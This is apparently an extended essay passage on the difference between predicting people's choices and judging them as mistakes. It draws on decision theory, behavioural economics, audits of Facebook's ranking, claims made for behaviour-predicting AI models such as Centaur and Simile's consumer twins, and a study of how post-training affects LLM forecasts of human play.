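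The two studies can't be compared directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a review only to people who had selected a rule and broken it, so they couldn't observe people who had rejected the rule from the start. Herweg and colleagues included those people but didn't test independence. The presentation probably mattered too. Both studies tested branch independence, which is close to Savage's principle that a shared outcome shouldn't affect a choice. 82% of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants in Ohio wanted this rule to choose for them, compared with 40% of Herweg and colleagues' participants in Bonn.

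This makes it harder to extrapolate from existing records. In Ohio, when people resolved a conflict by changing either their gambles or their rule, they changed the gambles about 79% of the time. A model that forecast 79% for the 240 clear cases in Bonn would get an NLL of 1.16, much worse than the 0.69 from a 50/50 guess. The categories don't match exactly, but the example shows how far a forecast can miss when the procedure changes.

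A better model could take the procedure into account and predict both results accurately. It might forecast that the same woman would reverse her choice in Ohio but keep it in Bonn. Even if both forecasts were right, somebody would still have to decide which procedure shows whether she made a mistake.

### Which conditions count as better

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa leaves this decision largely to the person who made the choice. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, he calls a way of behaving rational for someone if she doesn't want to change it when shown an analysis of it. In related work, he describes behaviour as irrational if it embarrasses the person once she sees the analysis. Regret about bad luck doesn't count. Someone who takes the 80% chance of 4,000 and wins nothing may wish she had taken the sure sum, but she has learned only how the gamble turned out. Her choice is irrational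 in Gilboa's sense if an argument about the choice itself makes her uneasy.

This definition lets Savage and Allais give different answers without either being irrational. It also counts a person as rational when she keeps two conflicting answers only because she didn't follow the explanation, a drawback Gilboa accepts.

Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, tried to teach people to recognise when one gamble dominates another. Participants switched between two displays of the same gambles, one of which split some of the chances, for example by showing a 10% chance of a prize as two 5% chances. The training barely reduced how often they chose the dominated gamble. They might have thought about dominance and rejected it, but it seems more likely that many still didn't see it. A researcher could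 keep explaining until they chose the dominant gamble, but she would then be using the correct answer to decide when they had reflected enough.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel start from all of a person's choices and then ask which ones to leave out. They describe a choice situation by its options and by the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the wording or the time of day. In their system, x is better for a person than y if

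she never chooses y when x is also available, in any choice situation that counts.

Suppose a woman takes a 25% chance of 3,000 over a 20% chance of 4,000 when the problem has two stages, but does the opposite when it has one. If every situation counts, she has chosen each option over the other, so the rule ranks neither higher and her choices show no mistake. If we leave out the one-stage version, the chance at the smaller prize is better for her, and choosing the larger one was a mistake. If we leave out the two-stage version instead, the chance at the larger prize is better for her, and her mistake was choosing the smaller one.

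Bernheim and Rangel would leave out a situation if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks left, sees no traffic and steps in front of a car coming from the right. We can tell that the visitor was wrong about the road without a theory of rational choice, so the first premise is plausible for mistakes of fact. But the respondents in 1979 knew all the amounts and probabilities. They might have benefited from seeing the problems in another way, but Savage and Allais disagreed about which way was better.

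### Whether there is a settled preference to find

Much of behavioural economics assumes that people have consistent underlying preferences but fail to follow them because their attention, information, reasoning and self-control are limited. The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this assumption treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody had shown that this inner agent exists.

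Their argument uses a cafeteria customer who takes whichever dessert is at the front of the display, cake or fruit. Even with full information, perfect attention and self-control, and unlimited powers of reasoning, he would not necessarily want the same dessert every time. He might notice that the display affects his appetite and see nothing wrong with that. If so, a model could predict his reflective choices perfectly, but they would still depend on the display, and the second premise, that he would settle on one choice, would be false.

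The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct particular errors, such as false beliefs, without assuming that anyone has a complete set of underlying rational preferences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that people often do have clear preferences in advance. A driver who asks for directions wants to reach her destination, and a good map helps her do so. But Sunstein accepted that people would sometimes be content with whichever outcome they were steered towards, so asking them afterwards wouldn't show which one to steer them towards.

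These replies work well for the driver and for the shopper who misread the price, but less well for someone with two conflicting answers. Dietrich and colleagues argue that economists who want to correct a person's choices must find a fault in the thinking behind a particular choice, not just an inconsistency. They also argue that a policy for the general public needs a standard of error that almost everyone accepts.

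Even when a person would settle on one choice after reconsidering, that choice may not be the right standard for judging the original. Suppose the man who ate the cake reconsiders the next morning and says he should have refused it. He has had more time to think, but he is no longer hungry, so giving up the cake is no longer a sacrifice. If he had reconsidered with the plate still in front of him, he might have defended his choice. A model could forecast both answers, but treating the morning's answer as the right one requires a further assumption.

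### What most people would call a mistake

In a simpler version of the reply, a model could learn to predict whether most people would call a choice a mistake. Researchers could collect these judgments in a survey, without asking the person who made the choice to reconsider it.

For some choices, popular opinion largely determines the right answer. A wedding guest who wants the other guests to find his outfit suitable has made a mistake if most of them don't. For other choices, popular opinion is evidence of the right answer, and how good that evidence is depends on who is judging. If 101 people judge a choice independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in the eighteenth century.

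Popular verdicts are therefore likely to be right about the misread price, which almost anyone can check. They are least reliable for errors that most people make. Most students got the Linda problem wrong. If they had judged someone else's answers, they would presumably have approved of the same error and called the correct answer a mistake. A model that predicted their verdicts perfectly would repeat the error, and surveying more people wouldn't help, because most of them would have the same misleading intuition.

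Popular verdicts can also be wrong when the judges don't know what the person wanted. Suppose a father playing chess with his daughter leaves his queen undefended because he wants her to take it. Most chess players would call the move a blunder if they didn't know his aim. Telling them his aim solves that problem, but somebody has to find it out first.

The model's predictions also depend on the wording of the survey. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory study, 83% of participants wanted the independence rule to determine their choices. A model trained on that answer would probably treat the common pair of choices from 1979 as containing a mistake. But when participants saw that their own choices broke the rule, they changed them in only 34% of conflicts. A model trained on those decisions would more often predict that people would leave both choices unchanged.

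## How prediction and judgement are confused in practice

Many systems in daily use record what people do, predict what people will do next, and treat the prediction as a guide to what people want. They do this without asking anyone to judge whether those choices were mistakes.

### Treating behaviour as a measure of what people want

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes a hypothetical smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. It never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of new foods that she turns out to like. But she can't resist Doritos, and until now she has coped by keeping only a few small bags in the house. Because she eats every bag, the pantry replaces the small bags with large ones and then orders more of them. It correctly predicts what she will eat, but she ends up eating far more Doritos than she wants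 to.

The manufacturer said the pantry would learn her preferences, but it learns to predict what she will eat. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, that the data don't record, so someone has to infer it from behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which measures how long a sound takes to return and uses physics to convert that time into a distance. Inferring what people want requires a theory of how wants lead to actions, and more records of their actions won't supply one. Armstrong and Mindermann proved a similar conclusion mathematically.

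Experts' decisions raise the same problem. Developers of systems that read X-rays rarely have an independent record of what was wrong with each patient, so they usually train the systems on radiologists' diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, according to research that Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite. They knew of no system that allowed for this, and developers typically didn't record how long the radiologist had been working.

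Suppose radiologists misread 10 of every 100 X-rays late in a shift. If systems are scored on how often they match those diagnoses, a system that copies the radiologists perfectly scores 100%, and a system that is always right about the patient scores 90%. Developers who pick the system with the higher score will pick the one that copies the errors.

In an audit of Facebook, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) compared the News Feed algorithm, which ranks posts from a user's friends, with the People You May Know algorithm, which suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 users, people reported giving more thought to adding friends than to reacting to posts. Agan and colleagues therefore expected News Feed to pick up more of the snap reactions that users wouldn't endorse on reflection.

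Researchers recorded the first 60 posts in the Facebook feeds of 662 users in the United States and asked them to rate each friend's post from 1 (can skip) to 7 (definitely want to see). Users gave similar ratings to posts by friends of their own race and by other friends. But when two posts had the same rating, News Feed placed the one by a friend of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims, the gap was 1.11 places. They detected no gap in People You May Know in either country.

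For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to or commented on. Friends of the user's own race had written 59.9% of these, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in the feed and 44.7% of the ten posts that users rated highest. A system that learned from reactions alone would overestimate how much these users wanted to see posts from friends of their own race.

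The comparison between the two algorithms is weaker evidence that haste is the cause. For suggested friends, the researchers asked users how well they knew the person rather than how much they wanted to add them, so the two tests don't hold the same thing constant. The researchers also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose films recommended by strangers. In one, people favoured recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points when rushed and 1.4 points when they had plenty of time. In the other, the preference wasn't statistically significant in either condition.

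### Reading a good match as understanding

Developers and their publicists often describe a model that matches human behaviour as one that understands people. In *AI That Thinks Like Us*, its press release for Centaur, Helmholtz Munich said that psychologists had previously been able either to explain how people think or to reliably predict what they do, and that the team had now built "a model that combines both". All the evidence in the release is about prediction. Later in the release, the researchers give a fairer account of what they had shown, describing looking inside Centaur for people's decision processes as their next step.

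The University of Michigan made a similar announcement about Be.FM, a model trained on data from more than 68,000 participants in experiments and about 20,000 survey respondents. In Sang (2025), *AI that thinks like us*, the lead researcher says the data help the model "reason about why people act the way they do". The main reported result is that Be.FM matched human behaviour more closely than general models such as GPT-4o did. This supports a claim about what people do, but it doesn't test whether the model correctly identifies people's reasons.

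Simile, a company in California, sells simulated versions of real consumers, known as twins, for businesses to survey. Simile says on its website that its simulations "show how and why" people respond to change. One of its investors wrote that the twins answer "what real people will do and why" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Simile's founder, Joon Sung Park, described a model that "encodes the diversity of people's values, preferences and tastes".

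Park also explained how Simile scores its simulations. The main measure is the total variation distance between the simulated answers and the real ones:

distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …),

where p₁ is the share of real people who give the first answer and q₁ is the share of simulated people who do. Park considers a distance below 0.15 strong enough evidence for a business decision.

In the first 1979 problem, 80% of people took the sure sum. If 70% of the twins take it, the distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10) = 0.10, which is good enough by Park's threshold. The distance is the same whether the twins represent people who like guarantees or people who misjudge an 80% chance, so it can't show that the model has captured anyone's values. If 5% of shoppers buy the more expensive coffee because they misread the label, 5% of a perfect set of twins will buy it too, and the manufacturer may conclude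 that those shoppers prefer it.

Simile can also ask the twins what they value. The answers would be predictions of what real people would say, so they would be no better a guide to what those people want than asking them directly.

Even as a measure of prediction, an accuracy figure can be hard to interpret. Simile claims to be 85% to 99% accurate (Dina, 2026, *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers*). In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies. They defined accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and the twin's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is about 83% accurate.

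| Source of the simulated answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| Language model with no information about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| Language model with demographic details only | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Full twin | 74.8% | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points higher than the 63% that random numbers get. The full twins were better than the simpler models at distinguishing one person from another, but the correlation was still low. These weren't Simile's twins, so the results don't measure how good its product is, but they show why a buyer should ask what score a simple guess would get.

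### Reporting a fitted number as irrationality

Researchers often use a number to summarise how far people's behaviour departs from a model. They may be tempted to report this number as a measure of how irrational people are.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of someone who prefers $5 today to $10 tomorrow, but prefers $10 next Sunday to $5 the day before. Economists can describe both choices with two numbers. They multiply the value of anything that isn't immediate by β, and multiply it again by δ for each day of delay. (This β is not the rationality β of the Boltzmann model.) Taking the $5 today means that

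5 > β × δ × 10.

Both of next weekend's payments are in the future, so β cancels out and waiting for the $10 means only that δ × 10 > 5. If δ is 0.99, any β below about 0.505, such as 0.4, fits both choices.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan say such estimates help economists work out which policies make consumers "better versus worse off", but the estimates can do this only after somebody decides which of the two choices to trust. An economist who reads β = 0.4 as a lack of self-control has assumed that the plan for next weekend shows what the person really wants. Another economist might think the person has good reasons to want money today and is too optimistic about how patient she will be next weekend. A savings account that locked up her money until Sunday would help her if the first economist is right and harm her if the second is.

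Agan and colleagues use a similar number in their model of Facebook users. For a post by someone outside the user's own group, the probability that she engages with it is

P(engage) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b))),

where u is how much she wants to see the post and b is her bias. If u is 2 and b is 0.2, she engages 83% of the time, compared with 88% if b is 0. But a user with no bias who values the post at 1.6 also engages 83% of the time, so her clicks can't show which user she is.

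The researchers get around this by treating users' ratings as what they want. They acknowledge that the bias in such ratings is "known (assumed) to be zero", and that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain. Their proposed fix for News Feed relies on the same assumption. Facebook would collect ratings from a small sample of users, learn which kinds of post get more or less engagement than the ratings would suggest, and adjust everyone's rankings accordingly. This seems reasonable, but a user might give her cousin's baby photos a 7 because she feels she ought to want to see them. In that case, scrolling past them would be better evidence of what she wants.

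The rationality parameter β is ambiguous in the same way, as in the example of the man who usually chose tea. If a study finds a lower β among one group of shoppers, those shoppers may make more mistakes or may just care less about which brand they get.

### Taking a sensible answer as a forecast

People also make the opposite mistake of treating a model's sensible answer as a forecast of what people will do. GPT-4o's predictions showed a similar error in Liu and colleagues' study, where they overestimated how closely people follow expected value.

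The training that makes chatbots useful may encourage this confusion. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In one game, a seller who profited from every sale told a buyer whether a product was good, and the buyer decided whether to believe the seller. In others, players split a sum of money, haggled over a price, or chose whether to cooperate.

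The base model predicted people better than its post-trained counterpart in 213 of 235 comparisons. Post-trained models still predicted people less well when asked what a human would do. Shapira and colleagues think this is because post-training rewards answers that people approve of, whereas real players bluff, bear grudges and retaliate. For example, a buyer who has been cheated twice may refuse the next offer out of spite, even if it is probably honest and a sensible adviser might tell her to accept.

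The result reversed when the players had no history with each other. The post-trained models predicted better than the base models in 57 of 71 comparisons on one-off games and in 62 of 90 on lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the three longer games where the researchers could test this. A company that checked a chatbot against one-off choices might therefore conclude that it predicts people well, use it to rehearse a long wage negotiation, and fail to foresee a staff walkout. The lottery result also only compares post-trained models with base models, so a post-trained model could do better and still predict choices that are more rational than the ones people make.

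Shapira and colleagues could test only models with public weights, because developers of the leading commercial models don't release the base versions. Among the models they tested, the advantage of base models in the longer games tended to grow with model size.

Some choices have no single sensible answer that could be mistaken for a forecast. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, but if you expect them to think of that, you should ask for 18, and so on. The best request therefore depends on how many steps ahead real people think. Nearly all the methods they tried for simulating players with LLMs failed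 to reproduce the spread of human answers.

### Why the confusion is easy

Prediction and judgement are confused partly because the same words describe both patterns in choices and verdicts on them. To a statistician, an error is the difference between a forecast and what happened. If a model gives an 80% chance that a woman will take the sure sum and she gambles, the error is in the forecast, and she may have chosen well. News Feed's gap of 1.19 places is a bias in the statistical sense even if every user is happy with it. Economists sometimes call choices rational when they mean only that the choices fit a formula.

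Park's interview contains a good example. He says, "Turns out, people are irrational," and then, "We have a lot of subjective values, preferences and tastes." But having tastes isn't irrational. Paying more for strawberry jam is a mistake if the buyer misread the label, but not if he dislikes apricot. When predicting sales, Simile can treat both cases as departures from buying the cheapest jar, which may be why it is easy to call both irrational.

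The confusion also persists because the common choice is often the correct one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan use baseball as an example of a case where the two differ. The rule book defines the strike zone, the area a pitch must pass through to count as a strike, as a rectangle. Umpires actually call a shorter, wider zone that is roughly oval, so a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval instead of the rectangle.

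Suppose 90 of every 100 pitches are easy to call and umpires get all of them right, but they get 4 of the other 10 wrong. A robot that copies them perfectly will be right by the rule book 96% of the time. The league might conclude that the robot has learned the rules, although it repeats all the umpires' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that, with simulated participants, the difference between approved and actual behaviour is "invisible where norms and behavior coincide".

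### When a forecast is enough

Many decisions require only a forecast. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two policymakers. One faces a drought and has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which depends on whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and only needs to know how likely rain is.

A supermarket ordering coffee is in the second policymaker's position. It should count the shopper who misreads the label, because she will still take a jar off the shelf. The company that makes Doritos could use the smart pantry's forecasts to plan production. Sang gives the example of a self-driving car that must predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross. The car should brake if she is likely to step out, whether or not stepping out is a mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that a social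 media company has no inversion problem if all it wants is engagement.

Forecasts are also useful for piloting a study. A researcher planning a new experiment on gambling doesn't want a question that everybody answers the same way. If Centaur predicts that 98% of people will take the sure sum, she can raise the gamble's prize before she recruits anyone. In the press release, Binz described Centaur as "like a virtual laboratory", which suits this use well. If the forecast is wrong, the real participants' choices will reveal the error.

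A forecast of people's behaviour isn't enough when the aim is to help them. Dina reports that the American pharmacy company CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's twins to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. The twins might correctly predict that daily text messages would get more patients to take their pills. The messages would help a patient who had forgotten her pills, but one who had stopped because they make her dizzy needs to talk to her doctor.

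The gap between predicting and judging is also harmless when everyone agrees on what is correct. A teacher can use a model to predict how many pupils will say that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, and she already knows that this answer is wrong. A baseball league can check its robot umpire against the rule book. In both cases, the forecast only has to estimate how common a mistake will be, because arithmetic or the rule book already determines what counts as one.

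A partial standard is sometimes enough to judge a choice as a mistake. People click on the top results of a web search too often, even when a lower result answers their question better. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eyes, and developers used the findings to improve the rankings. They didn't need a full theory of what users want, because hardly anyone searches the web just to click on the top result.

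### Questions to ask about a claim

When readers see a claim that a model understands people, they can ask what the developers scored, what they compared it with, and who set the standard for what people want or which choices are mistakes. The table applies these questions to five claims, some of them hypothetical.

| Claim | What was scored | Compared with | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
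| Simulated consumers capture people's values | Share of twins giving each answer | Share of real people giving it | Nobody |
| A system reads X-rays like an expert | Its diagnoses | Radiologists' recorded diagnoses | The radiologists, including the tired ones |
| News Feed favours users' own group more than they want | Position of each post | Users' ratings of the posts | Agan and colleagues, who treated the ratings as what users want |
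| A person with β = 0.4 lacks self-control | How well β and δ fit her choices | The same choices | The economist who trusted her plan for next weekend |
| A robot umpire knows the strike zone | Its calls | Umpires' calls | The umpires, not the rule book |

A model may predict sales very well even if nobody has set a standard for what counts as a mistake. But a company that wants to use the model to correct its customers' mistakes will first have to set that standard and explain why its customers should accept it.
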